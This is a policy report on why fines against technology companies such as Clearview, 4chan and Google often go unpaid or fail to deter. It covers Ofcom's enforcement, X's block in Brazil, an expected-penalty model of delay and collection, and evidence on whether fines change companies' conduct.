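Clearview says that it has no place of business or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. The Dutch regulator disagreed, because the company processes data about people in the Netherlands. The GDPR also requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU so that regulators have someone to contact, but the penalty for not doing so is another fine. EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview because of illegal data collection* lists Clearview's failure to appoint a representative among the breaches in the Dutch decision.

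Regulators and campaigners have since turned to people and organisations they can reach. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face large penalties for using Clearview, and began investigating whether the company's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law allows prison sentences for some data protection offences, so a conviction could make it risky for a manager to travel to Europe, whether or not the company paid its fines. None of these steps would directly collect the fines.

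Greek officials never expected to collect their €20 million fine. They had considered a reprimand but chose the fine for its symbolic value, two sources at the authority told Solomon. Symbolic fines make the share of fines collected harder to interpret, because a regulator that doesn't expect payment can set any amount the law allows.

Clearview has been more cooperative where courts can reach it. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of American privacy claims about much the same practice as the European ones. The settlement gave the people affected a 23% stake in the company, then worth an estimated $52 million.

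### What happened to Ofcom's fines

Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and must give it at least 28 days to pay. Most of its early cases have involved small services, often pornography sites without age checks.

Nearly all the fined companies appear to be foreign. Between April 2025 and June 2026, Ofcom fined nine companies that were based outside the UK or did not state their location a total of £6.1 million, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (August 2026). It then fined the provider of fapello.com £630,000 in July and another pornography provider £730,000 in September. If neither had been fined before, the total is 11 providers and about £7.5 million, which matches the letter to the Lords and suggests that no British company was fined before July.

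The amount collected was harder to find out. In June 2026 Ofcom refused a request for the total, arguing that the law barred it from disclosing information about particular businesses (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It refused a second request in August for the same reason, although the applicant had offered to accept broad bands such as "£100,001–£1 million". Less than two months later, Ofcom gave Parliament the exact figure.

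The share paid has barely changed. *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, a report by Hoddinott and Storey for the radio station LBC, found that early in 2026 Ofcom had collected £55,000 of just over £3 million, a little under 2%. The £55,000 all came from Itai Tech, which ran a "nudification" site for making fake nude images. The second company to pay must have paid about £80,000. Two of the six fined companies still had time left to pay when LBC reported, so the headline made the problem look slightly worse than it was. By October, the deadline had passed for most of the money.

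Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, discussed the fines with a House of Commons committee on 20 October. The political website Guido Fawkes reported that companies had paid two of eleven fines, but eleven is the number of providers, not fines. It also reported that four of the sites had blocked UK users and three were operating unchanged (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*). The other four presumably include sites that added age checks.

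Payment and compliance have often come apart, as the best-documented cases show.

| Provider | Fines | Payment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech | £55,000 | Paid | Blocked UK users |
| AVS Group | £1.05m | Unpaid in early 2026 | Added age checks |
| Provider of fapello.com | £630,000 | Not disclosed | Blocked UK users |
| Pornography provider fined in September 2026 | £730,000 | Not disclosed | Added age checks |
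| 4chan | £546,000 | Refused | Refused to comply |

The AVS case shows why a company might comply with the rules and still not pay its fine. Age checks let AVS keep its British audience without the threat of a court order to block the site. Paying the £1.05 million would have gained it very little, since Ofcom had no easy way to collect it.

Ofcom's director of enforcement, Suzanne Cater, told LBC that the regulator measured success by outcomes, not by the money it recovered. Ofcom has an obvious interest in using that measure, because it has recovered so little. Still, a site that blocks UK users or checks their age makes it harder for British children to see pornography, even if it doesn't pay the fine. Ofcom (2026) reported in August that some sites had taken these steps after informal contact, before it had opened an investigation.

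### 4chan v Ofcom

The American message board 4chan has gone furthest in refusing Ofcom's demands. In 2025 Ofcom asked it for its assessment of the risk from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue. 4chan provided neither, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus daily penalties that eventually reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom added £450,000 for failing to use age checks, £50,000 over the risk assessment and £20,000 over its terms of service. 4chan replied that it had "not been in the mood for 250 years" to discuss the matter (Brown, 2026, *4chan Sends Hilarious, Hamster-Filled Reminder*).

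By then 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in Washington. Both said they had no operations in the UK, as 404 Media's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Sue the UK Over Its Age Verification Law* reported in August 2025. They argued that Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. They also argued that Ofcom should have served its papers under a legal assistance treaty instead of by email, according to the law firm Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void and will make excellent hamster bedding*.

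Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits, and he found that the exception for commercial activity did not apply because Ofcom had acted as a regulator, not a business. He wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (quoted in Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act Enforcement*).

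Ofcom won, but the opinion gave it little hope of collecting the money. Contreras noted that Ofcom would probably need an American court to enforce a judgment against companies with no presence abroad. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and they are "not necessarily required" to enforce penal judgments even when those are constitutional.

4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, treats these remarks as settling the dispute. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), he argues that Ofcom has admitted it cannot enforce the Online Safety Act in America. Dawes's statement to the Commons committee was narrower. She said that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money". The judge's remarks do not bind later courts, and he did not decide whether Ofcom's demands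 were unconstitutional.

The constitutional argument may also be weaker than Byrne suggests. More than 80% of the fine concerns age checks for pornography, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring such checks. An American judge might therefore find that part of the fine constitutional. The rule against enforcing foreign penalties is the bigger obstacle for Ofcom, because it applies whether or not the British law would be constitutional in the United States. Byrne is probably right that 4chan will never have to pay, as long as it keeps its assets out of the UK.

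Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would go further than refusing to enforce such fines. They would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom and let Americans sue foreign regulators over what the bills' supporters regard as censorship. Byrne campaigns for the GRANITE Act. Neither bill was law in October 2026. Fines on companies like 4chan are already almost impossible to collect, so the bills would make little difference to them. The bills could matter more for American companies with property in the UK, since Ofcom might collect a fine in London and then face a claim for damages in the United States.

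Few American companies have refused Ofcom's demands as openly as 4chan. By Byrne's count, about 200 American platforms received demands and only four refused, all of them his clients. Other platforms may have ignored Ofcom without saying so, but judging by his count, many companies seem to deal with a regulator even when it could not easily collect a fine from them.

### Blocking a service or cutting off its income

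If a regulator cannot reach a company, it may be able to reach the businesses that connect the company to its users. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment companies, advertising networks and similar businesses to stop serving a site, and can order internet providers or app stores to block access to it. These orders do not depend on a foreign court, because many of the businesses that must carry them out operate in the UK.

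Ofcom can apply only while a site is still breaking its duties under the Act. It cannot ask a court to block a site just because the owner has not paid a fine. Griffiths asked the Lords committee to consider changing this, along with several other limits:

- allowing orders against sites that have stopped breaking the law but could easily start again, for example by lifting a block on UK users
- lowering the evidence needed for an urgent temporary order from a likely breach to reasonable suspicion, where there is a risk of serious harm
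- making clear that an order can be extended to copies of a site without a new court application

He also suggested a power for Ofcom itself to require urgent action from a provider, without going to court first.

The power to act on non-payment alone would mainly affect sites that now comply but have not paid, such as AVS in early 2026. Ofcom can already apply for orders against the three sites that have changed nothing. A site that has blocked UK users has already given up its British income, so it would lose no more from a second block unless it planned to return.

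There is a good case for putting pressure on foreign sites that skip age checks. At present, such a site can add the checks once Ofcom catches it and keep the money it earned without them. If it never pays the fine, it has an advantage over competitors that obeyed the law from the start.

However, a large fine might drive the site out of the UK. Suppose a site makes a profit of £100,000 a year from British users and discounts future income at 20%, a plausible rate for a risky business. Access to the UK is then worth about £500,000 to it. If it faced a £1 million fine and a threat of blocking, it would do better to leave than to pay. Adults in Britain would lose a service that had become lawful, and the government would still not collect the fine.

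Cutting off payments and advertising seems a better response to an unpaid fine than blocking the site, because it reduces the owner's income without directly stopping people from using the service. It would be less effective against a site that earns little from Britain.

Users can also get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country. Byrne says this makes the measures Ofcom wants easy to defeat, and that 4chan has already accepted that it may lose its ordinary UK access. A block can still cost a site money, because many people will not bother with a VPN and advertisers who want British customers have less reason to pay for visitors who appear to be elsewhere.

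### X in Brazil

Brazil used blocking against a much larger company in 2024. X had refused court orders to remove accounts that Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes was investigating, and in August it closed its Brazilian office. Moraes set a deadline for X to appoint a legal representative in the country. X missed the deadline, and on 30 August he ordered internet providers to block the service. He also threatened fines of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for people who used a VPN to reach X.

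X gave in within weeks. It appointed a representative, removed the accounts and paid its outstanding fines of about 28.6 million reais, or roughly $5 million. The judge restored access on 8 October.

This case is weaker support for Ofcom's request than it looks, because the block did not produce most of the money. X had closed its Brazilian office, but in September the court had already taken 18.35 million reais, or 64% of the total, from bank accounts that X and Starlink held in the country. Starlink is a satellite internet service owned by SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, and the judge treated it and X as part of the same group.

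The block may explain why X paid the remaining 10 million reais and obeyed the orders, although the seizures also put pressure on X. But Brazil was one of X's biggest markets, and $5 million was a small price for getting it back. A small foreign site with a large fine and few British users would lose more by paying than by being blocked.

Brazil's approach also gives companies less chance to contest a mistake than Ofcom's proposal would. In Brazil, one judge ordered the accounts removed, blocked X and took money from Starlink, a separate company, to cover X's fines. Starlink objected that it had nothing to do with the dispute. In the UK, Ofcom would have to persuade an independent court before anyone blocked a site, which would be slower.

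### Which companies regulators can reach

Large technology companies usually have subsidiaries, offices, staff, bank accounts and customers in Europe, and many earn too much there to leave. X, for example, met the deadline for covering its EU fine in March 2026, although it was contesting the fine in court. The unpaid fines on Clearview and 4chan are therefore poor evidence that Google or Meta could refuse to pay.

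A regulator's chance of collecting a fine depends less on a company's nationality than on where it keeps its assets and earns its money. Clearview and Google are both American, but Clearview told the Dutch regulator that it had no business in the EU, while Google has its European base in Ireland. A small company with a British bank account is easier to collect from than a bigger one in Belize, where the facial recognition company PimEyes is believed to be registered.

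A single collection rate for both groups would be misleading. A rate based on the number of companies would look nearly hopeless because of the small foreign sites, even though all of Ofcom's online safety fines together are worth less than 1% of Meta's €1.2 billion Irish fine. Those sites would barely affect a rate based on value, so a regulator could report excellent collection while dozens of harmful services ignored it.

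Griffiths thinks larger firms are more likely to pay Ofcom's fines, and more likely to have UK assets it could pursue if they don't. His prediction is consistent with Google's payments to the European Commission, but Ofcom's own record so far offers little evidence either way. The big companies have so far fought Ofcom in court. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, said that Meta had sued the regulator three times. He also said that Ofcom's head of legal was one of two lawyers in court that week against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X.

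## How delay and non-payment weaken deterrence

When a company decides whether to break a rule, a fine is only a possibility. The regulator may never act, a court may cut the fine, and payment may come ten years later or not at all. So a €100 million fine can fail to deter a breach that earns €16 million, even if the company is rich and eventually pays everything it owes.

### Becker's model

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in a 1968 article, reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). In his model, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money in other ways. A company that weighs only money breaks a rule if the gain exceeds the *expected penalty*. In the simplest case, this is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. A 30% chance of paying a €100 million fine is an expected penalty of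 €30 million, so the company would break the rule for a gain of €40 million but not for €20 million.

The model also gives a rule for setting fines. Suppose a breach causes harm *h* and the company has a chance *p* of paying a fine *f*. The expected penalty is *p* × *f*. For that to equal the harm, the fine must be:

f = h ÷ p

If the harm is €20 million and the chance that the company pays is 30%, the fine should be about €67 million, which is the harm divided by the chance of payment. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) trace this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 in their economics dictionary entry, *Law, public enforcement of*. They would also add the state's cost of imposing the fine, since the breach causes that cost too.

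Under this rule, a company still breaks the law when it gains more than others lose. Becker considered this an advantage in competition law, because economists disagree about whether some restrictive practices do more harm than good. Companies would drop the practices that did more harm and keep the rest. A legislature that wants no breaches at all must make the expected penalty exceed the most any company could gain.

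Halving the chance of a fine while doubling its size leaves the expected penalty unchanged, but Becker showed that it can still change behaviour. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to a bigger fine, while those who enjoy it respond more to a higher chance of being caught. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the best policy in his model is very high fines and few investigators, because raising a fine costs the state almost nothing.

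### Adding courts, delay and collection

The expected penalty for a technology company also depends on what happens after the announcement:

D = p × s × c × F × (1 + i)^T ÷ (1 + r)^(L + T)

- *D* is the expected penalty, valued at the start of the breach.
- *p* is the chance of being fined.
- *s* is the survival share, the part of the fine that the courts leave in place.
- *c* is the chance that the regulator collects a fine once it is payable.
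- *F* is the announced fine.
- *L* is the number of years from the breach to the decision.
- *T* is the number of years from the decision to final payment.
- *i* is the yearly interest charged during *T*.
- *r* is the company's discount rate, the yearly return it expects on its money.

Dividing the fine by (1 + *r*) for each year of delay accounts for what the company can earn on the money before paying. At an annual return of 8%, a company that has to pay €100 million in ten years could cover it by investing about €46 million now.

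Suppose a company has a 30% chance of being fined €100 million, a survival share of 80% and a discount rate of 8%, and that it always pays what it owes. The decision comes after four years, and the company pays six years later, without interest.

1. The 30% chance of being fined reduces €100 million to €30 million.
2. Court reductions bring this down to €24 million.
3. Ten years of discounting at 8% leave €11.1 million.

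These inputs are illustrative, but most have some basis in the record. A study by John Connor and Robert Lande estimated that regulators catch about 30% of cartels, according to PYMNTS, a trade news site. The survival share falls within the likely range for the Commission's large technology cases, and six years is less time than Google took to pay either of its final Commission fines.

The payment rules make a large difference:

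| Rule | Expected penalty (€m) |
|---|---|
| Payment after the appeal, no interest | 11.1 |
| Payment after the appeal, 3.5% interest | 13.7 |
| Payment at the decision, refunds earn 8% | 17.6 |
| Payment after the appeal, no interest, 20% chance of collection | 2.2 |

The first row resembles the Irish system, and the second resembles a Commission fine covered by a bank guarantee when the central bank's rate is 2%. In the third row, the company pays €100 million at the decision and on average gets €20 million back. The refund earns the same 8% the company could have earned elsewhere, so the company loses nothing by waiting for it, and only the four years before the decision reduce the penalty. The last row describes a company that is hard to collect from. If the chance of collection were 2%, about the share Ofcom had collected by October 2026, the expected penalty would be €0.2 million.

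Now suppose the breach earns the company €4 million at the end of each of the four years before the decision. The gain totals €16 million and is worth €13.2 million at the start of that period. The breach is therefore profitable if the company pays the fine after the appeal without interest, but not if it owes 3.5% interest or has to pay at the decision. Discounting reduces the fine much more than the gain because the fine is due later.

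The Commission's rules let a company choose between paying in cash and providing a bank guarantee. If the company in the example paid in cash and refunds earned only 3.5%, the expected penalty would be €18.6 million. With a guarantee, it is €13.7 million plus the bank's fees. This choice therefore lowers the expected penalty by about a quarter before fees.

Payment rules also affect how much a regulator can get in a settlement. Once the company has received the €100 million fine, an appeal that suspends payment for six years without interest reduces its expected cost to about €50 million. The company would then settle for at most that amount plus the legal costs it would save. If it had to pay when the decision was issued and any refund earned 8% interest, it would settle for up to €80 million plus those costs. Polinsky and Shavell point out that settlements tend to weaken deterrence anyway,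 because a company settles only if it expects to be better off by doing so.

### The chance of being fined matters more than delay

In the example, the 70% chance of escaping a fine reduces the expected penalty by 70%, while ten years of delay without interest reduce it by 54%. The six years after the decision would alone reduce it by 37%. Fining every breach, with the same delay, would raise the expected penalty from €11.1 million to €37.1 million. Collecting fines immediately, but still fining only 30% of breaches, would raise it to €24 million. Delay would have to last almost 16 years to reduce the expected penalty by 70%.

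This ranking depends on the discount rate. Earlier calculations in this report used 3%, roughly what a company might earn on cash it sets aside, while 8% is closer to what it might expect from investing in its business. A young company short of money might use 15%.

| Discount rate | Payment after appeal, no interest (€m) | Payment after appeal, 3.5% interest (€m) | Payment at the decision (€m) |
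|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17.9 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| 8% | 11.1 | 13.7 | 17.6 |
| 15% | 5.9 | 7.3 | 13.7 |

The last column assumes that refunds earn the company's own discount rate. Above a rate of about 13%, ten years of delay weaken deterrence more than the low chance of being fined does. For a company with as much spare cash as Google, 3% may be the better assumption. At that rate, delay matters much less than in the main example.

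Delay may be easier to fix than the low chance of being fined, even if the low chance weakens deterrence more. In the main example, requiring companies to deposit the fine when the decision is issued would increase the expected penalty as much as raising the chance of a fine from 30% to 48%. Raising the chance that much would mean catching 60% more breaches, which would take many more investigators, while a deposit rule mainly requires a change in the law.

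The 30% figure is also the least certain part of the calculation, since nobody can count the breaches that regulators miss. Compared with secret cartels, the chance of being fined could be higher for breaches anyone can see, such as those in a website's cookie banner, and lower for data handling inside a company. The figure must also cover the whole life of a breach. A 15% chance each year becomes a 56% chance over five years, so using the yearly figure would make fines look far too weak.

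Regulators can learn about more breaches by offering lower fines to companies that report their own. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the reduced fine should be just below the expected penalty for staying silent. A company in the main example would prefer to report the breach at the start and pay €11 million. Deterrence would hardly change, but the regulator would avoid a four-year investigation and could limit the harm much sooner.

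Delay before the decision is harder to offset with interest, because the Commission charges interest only from the payment deadline, however long the investigation takes. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2014) made a similar criticism of American cartel fines, which it said did not explicitly include interest for the years between the overcharge and the fine. A growing company may still face a larger fine after a delay, because European regulators calculate the maximum from recent turnover.

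### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot pay more in fines than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Shavell also imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. Because most of the possible loss would fall on others, the company might build a plant that is too dangerous to be worthwhile and then spend too little on safety.

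This problem differs from that of a company the regulator cannot find or reach. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate the two in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* and say that economists had often used the same terms for both. The distinction matters because a higher fine can help with only one of them.

Suppose two companies each risk a €100 million fine. The first can afford it, but the regulator has only a 20% chance of collecting it. The second has only €20 million, but the regulator is certain to collect that amount. With the other numbers from the main example and no interest, both face an expected penalty of €2.2 million. If the regulator doubles the fine to €200 million and the first company can still afford it, that company's expected penalty rises to €4.4 million, while the second's stays at €2.2 million.

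Delay can also leave a company unable to pay a fine it could once have paid. Polinsky and Shavell note that companies may hide assets by moving them to related firms or offshore accounts. A six-year appeal gives the owners plenty of time to do this or to spend the money. A bank guarantee protects against this after the decision, but some companies are already too poor to get one.

A company that can't pay for all the damage an accident would cause has too little financial reason to prevent one. Suppose a safeguard costs €10 million and reduces the chance of a €1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. It prevents €20 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a company that has only €400 million to pay for an accident would save just €8 million by installing the safeguard (2% of €400 million), so it would have no financial reason to do so. Fining companies for inadequate precautions is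 one way around this problem, because the fine can be much smaller than the damage an accident would cause.

A fine for not having the safeguard would need to carry an expected penalty of only €20 million to make the safeguard the cheaper choice. With a 30% chance of being fined and no other losses, the fine would have to be €67 million. With all the losses in the main example, it would have to be €180 million, which the company could still afford.

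Shavell found a related advantage in negligence liability, under which a company that takes proper care owes nothing after an accident. The company in the example would then save €12 million on average by installing the safeguard, because it would avoid the entire 3% chance of losing €400 million. Both approaches require an authority to know what proper care is, which is harder than measuring the damage afterwards, especially for a new technology.

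Governments can also require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance before they start a risky activity. Companies with few assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If a person with $30,000 in assets insured against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses he would never have had to pay.

According to Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (2005), compulsory insurance works well when insurers can see how careful their customers are. When they cannot, compulsory insurance may make customers less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Both compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements can also keep out small companies whose activities would have been worthwhile.

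### Legal limits on fines

In theory, a regulator could offset every loss in the formula by raising the fine. In the main example, each euro of announced fine adds only 11 cents to the expected penalty, so deterring €20 million of harm requires the €180 million fine above. That is 2.7 times the €67 million that Becker's simple rule gives.

The law often forbids a fine that large. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, a number of jurisdictions cap competition fines to keep them proportionate and avoid bankrupting companies. For a company with €1 billion in turnover, the GDPR maximum of 4% is €40 million. With the losses in the main example, the expected penalty is €4.4 million, or 0.44% of one year's turnover. Any breach worth more than that would be profitable even if the regulator always imposed the maximum. The 10% cap in EU competition law raises the threshold to 1.1%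 of turnover.

The threshold is particularly low for long breaches, because the gain grows every year while the cap depends on the turnover of a single year. Once a company expects the maximum fine, it also has no financial reason to limit the harm. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a factory that faces the same penalty for releasing a small or a large amount of a pollutant into a river may as well release the large amount.

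Houba, Motchenkova and Wen (2011) built these legal limits into a model of companies that can repeatedly agree to raise prices. Because the fines could not bankrupt them, cartels in the model kept unusually high profits. The best fines within the limits made smaller price rises more attractive to cartels than bigger ones. Capped fines may therefore be better at reducing the harm from breaches than at stopping them, provided regulators save the maximum for the worst cases.

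Economists disagree about how far cartel fines fall short of the level needed to deter. Connor and Lande estimated that expected penalties were only 9% to 21% of a company's expected profit from a cartel, PYMNTS reported. Allain, Boyer and colleagues concluded in *Are cartel fines optimal?* that recent Commission fines were high enough in a significant number of cases. Their model accounts for how fines affect a cartel's ability to stop its members from cheating. A dominant company acting alone doesn't have that problem, so their more optimistic result is a weak guide to most large technology fines.

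Raising fines without changing the payment rules gives companies more reason to prolong their appeals, because the saving from delay grows in proportion to the fine, while legal costs probably do not.

### Managers, legal costs and mistakes

The formula treats a company as a single decision-maker, but the managers who approve a breach may have left long before the company pays. If their bonuses depend on this year's profit, a fine due in ten years may hardly affect their decision, even if shareholders want them to take it seriously. Ginsburg and Wright (2010) argue that, for this reason, ever-higher company fines are the wrong response to cartels, and that the individuals responsible should face sufficient penalties themselves. A company could reclaim some bonuses, but a manager's savings would cover very little of a €1 billion fine.

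Accounting rules reduce this problem somewhat. A company generally has to record a loss once the loss is probable and the company can estimate the amount, which may be years before it pays. If it records the fine when the decision is issued, its reported profit falls then, and managers whose pay depends on profit are affected after four years instead of ten. But the company can still invest the money until it pays, and it may record nothing if it expects to win its appeal.

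Legal costs increase the expected penalty, though not by much in a large case. If the company spent €1 million a year on lawyers during the six-year appeal, the expected penalty would rise from €11.1 million to about €12.1 million. Management time and uncertainty would add more. A company that dislikes risk would also pay more than the expected penalty to avoid a 30% chance of a very large fine, so the formula may understate deterrence for smaller businesses whose survival is at stake.

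Wrongful fines weaken deterrence because they also punish companies that obey the law. A company's financial incentive to comply is how much more it expects to pay if it breaks the rule than if it follows it. Suppose the chance of being fined is 30% for a company that breaks the rule and 5% for one that follows it. Compliance then reduces the chance by only 25 percentage points, so the incentive is €9.3 million, down from €11.1 million if compliant companies were never fined. Unclear rules can instead lead cautious companies to take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault. Careful judicial review can strengthen deterrence if it mainly removes mistaken fines, even though it lowers the survival share.

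Companies also act on their own estimate of the chances, which may be quite wrong. A record fine in the news could make managers overestimate the danger, at least until their lawyers explain how long an appeal takes. Large technology companies have been through enough cases to estimate well, but a small company that has never dealt with a regulator is more likely to take the announced figure at face value.

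## Whether fines change what companies do

In 2024 Google paid its fine over shopping search, and in July 2026 the Commission fined it again, partly for favouring its own shopping results. In the Android case, Google changed its conduct seven years before it paid. The amount a regulator has collected is therefore a poor guide to whether a company has stopped breaking the rules.

A company may change its behavior after a fine for other reasons, so to show that the fine caused the change, researchers have to estimate what the company would have done without it. They can do this by looking at similar companies that weren't fined, for example, or at countries that didn't impose a fine. Few studies of technology companies make such an estimate. Many measure share prices instead, which reflect what investors expect and only indirectly what companies do.

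### The order that comes with the fine

A decision that fines a company usually also orders it to end the breach. According to the European Commission, two DMA decisions against Google in July 2026 gave the company 60 days to comply before it risked periodic penalties, which are further fines that build up for as long as a company ignores an order. These penalties are limited to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*).

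Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in €403 million every 55 hours, the privacy company Proton calculated, according to TechRadar's *Google will pay off its new €403M GDPR fine*. That is about €176 million a day, which puts the maximum penalty at about €8.8 million a day, or €3.2 billion a year. If Google ignored one of the orders, the penalties could exceed both DMA fines combined in less than four months.

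Periodic penalties avoid some of the weaknesses of ordinary fines. The regulator is already watching, so the company is unlikely to escape notice, and the company can end the penalties at any time by complying. It only has to compare the breach's daily earnings with the daily penalty. But if a company makes some changes and says they are enough, the Commission has to show that they fall short, which can turn into another long case.

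The threat seems to have worked on Google in 2018. Google appealed against the Android decision that October but did not ask for the order to be suspended (Meyer, 2018, *Google Appeals That $5 Billion EU Android Antitrust Fine*). It had until the end of the month to comply. Companies have also changed their practices without paying a fine, as Amazon did before a court annulled its Luxembourg fine and as AVS did when it added age checks in Britain.

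Microsoft was slower to comply. Its penalties for not following the Commission's 2004 decision were well above the original fine, even after a court reduced them. In 2009 it agreed to offer Windows users a choice of browsers, but one version of Windows lacked the choice screen from May 2011 to July 2012, so about 15 million users didn't see it. Microsoft blamed a technical error and accepted responsibility. The Commission fined it €561 million, or about €37 per affected user.

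### What Google changed, and what it achieved

The 2017 Shopping decision required Google to treat rival price-comparison sites no worse than its own, but the Commission let Google choose how. Google moved its comparison service into a separate business unit, according to Hausfeld's *Antitrust remedies in digital markets*, an article by lawyers for Google's rivals. Google also began auctioning places in the box of product pictures above its search results. Fortune (2018) reported that Google's own service bids in the same auctions.

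Rivals said this made little difference. Kelkoo, a comparison site, told Search Engine Land that its revenue from general search traffic fell 62% in 2017, to €2.3 million. Three years after the decision, 25 comparison sites commissioned an analysis of 10.5 billion clicks. It found that less than 1% of traffic through Google Shopping went to rival comparison sites, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Rivals Accuse Google Shopping Of Not Playing Fair*.

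The sites stood to benefit from that result, but the EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, had reached a similar view in 2019. She said merchants might be getting more clicks, but "we still do not see much traffic for viable competitors" (quoted in Wordtracker's *EU’s antitrust chief says Google’s shopping remedy not working*). Rivals had asked the Commission to open non-compliance proceedings, but it apparently never imposed periodic penalties in the case.

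Google maintained, with some justification, that it had complied. The Commission had accepted the auction, and EU law allows only remedies that are proportionate and necessary to end the breach, as Truth on the Market's *Case closed* (2021) pointed out. The Knight Georgetown Institute argued in a submission to the UK's competition authority that Google had followed the wording of the order while making sure that the order did not restore competition. For example, Google had kept demoting rival sites in its unpaid results.

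The traffic figures cannot settle this dispute, because shoppers may have been abandoning comparison sites anyway, and nobody seems to have compared the European sites with similar ones in countries where Google changed nothing. The evidence shows that Google altered its results page and that its rivals did not recover.

Researchers have measured the effect of the Android decision much better. From April 2019 Google showed European users screens that let them install other search engines and browsers, according to *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo. Google later auctioned places on a new version of the search screen. The search engine DuckDuckGo won places in every EU country in the first two auctions. Its chief executive said of the first set that "nothing happened", according to Search Engine Land's *Google's search choice screen had virtually no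 effect on search market share*.

Decarolis and colleagues compared how search engines' market shares changed after authorities acted against Google's default settings with how they changed in countries that had no similar intervention. The intervention in Europe reduced Google's share by less than one percentage point, while its share fell by more than ten points in Russia and Turkey. The results differed partly because of how many users each intervention covered.

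This design identifies the causal effect of changing default settings on market share, but it doesn't show why Google made the change. Google introduced the European screens within a year of the Commission's decision, so the case almost certainly prompted them, but nobody can say how much was due to the €4.3 billion fine and how much to the order and the threat of daily penalties.

Google's recent changes under the DMA are even harder to attribute. Before the July 2026 fines, it had removed its flights unit from the search page and begun testing other layouts, which the Commission called "substantial progress towards compliance". It had also introduced new app store fees on 30 June, three weeks before the decision. But Google might have introduced those fees, which apply worldwide, without the DMA, because the games company Epic had already beaten it in an American court over its billing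 rules and the UK was running its own investigation.

### Repeat infringement

The Commission took into account the gravity, duration and recurrence of the breaches when it set the DMA fines, but did not say how much recurrence had added. The €460 million fine for favouring Google's own services covered hotels, transport and sports results as well as shopping, but was less than a fifth of the €2.42 billion Shopping fine.

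The length of the breaches explains much of the gap between the two fines. The Shopping breach lasted about nine and a half years, so its fine came to roughly €250 million a year. If the DMA breach began when the Commission designated Google as a gatekeeper in September 2023, its fine was about €160 million a year. The comparison is rough because the Commission calculates the two kinds of fine differently, but it shows no sign of a large surcharge for a repeat offender.

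Google's second breach differed slightly from its first. In the Shopping case, the Commission had to show that Google's conduct harmed competition. The DMA forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own services more favourably, without requiring proof of such harm. A company could therefore correct the first problem and still break the newer rule.

Large companies outside technology have also broken competition law repeatedly. In a sample of 97 listed companies that the Commission had found in breach, the chemicals group BASF was involved in five infringements, and Solvay and Bayer in four each, according to Langus, Motta and Aguzzoni (2010), in *The effect of EU antitrust investigations and fines on a firm's valuation*. These counts alone do not show that fines failed to deter the companies, because a company that sells many products can belong to several cartels at once, all formed before its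 first fine. Only breaches that began or continued after a fine are evidence that it failed to deter.

### Cookie banners after the French fines

A fine on one company may also change what others do. On 31 December 2021, France's CNIL fined Google and Meta because their cookie banners had no "reject" button next to the "accept" button. Google then redesigned its banners across the EU.

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct the banners on 11,364 sites in 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout September 2018 to September 2024, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% to 30.7%, with the biggest increases in 2022 and 2024.

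The study reports that 16% more French sites were compliant by March 2022, and a further 22% by September, after Google had announced its new design. Compliance had not jumped similarly when the CNIL published its recommendations in January 2020 or when its grace period ended in March 2021. This timing suggests that the fines increased compliance where advice alone had not. But only 81 French sites had a banner throughout, so each increase involved at most about 18 sites.

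The comparison between countries suggests the opposite. Across 23 countries, the share of sites with a reject button correlated at 0.62 with whether the regulator had published guidance and at 0.42 with the number of enforcement cases. With so few countries, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. Neither correlation shows causation, since a country that cares about privacy may have both an active regulator and careful website owners. In Slovakia, 43% of sites had a reject button in 2024, with no recorded cases or guidance. Denmark had the highest share, 61%, although the data showed no fines there.

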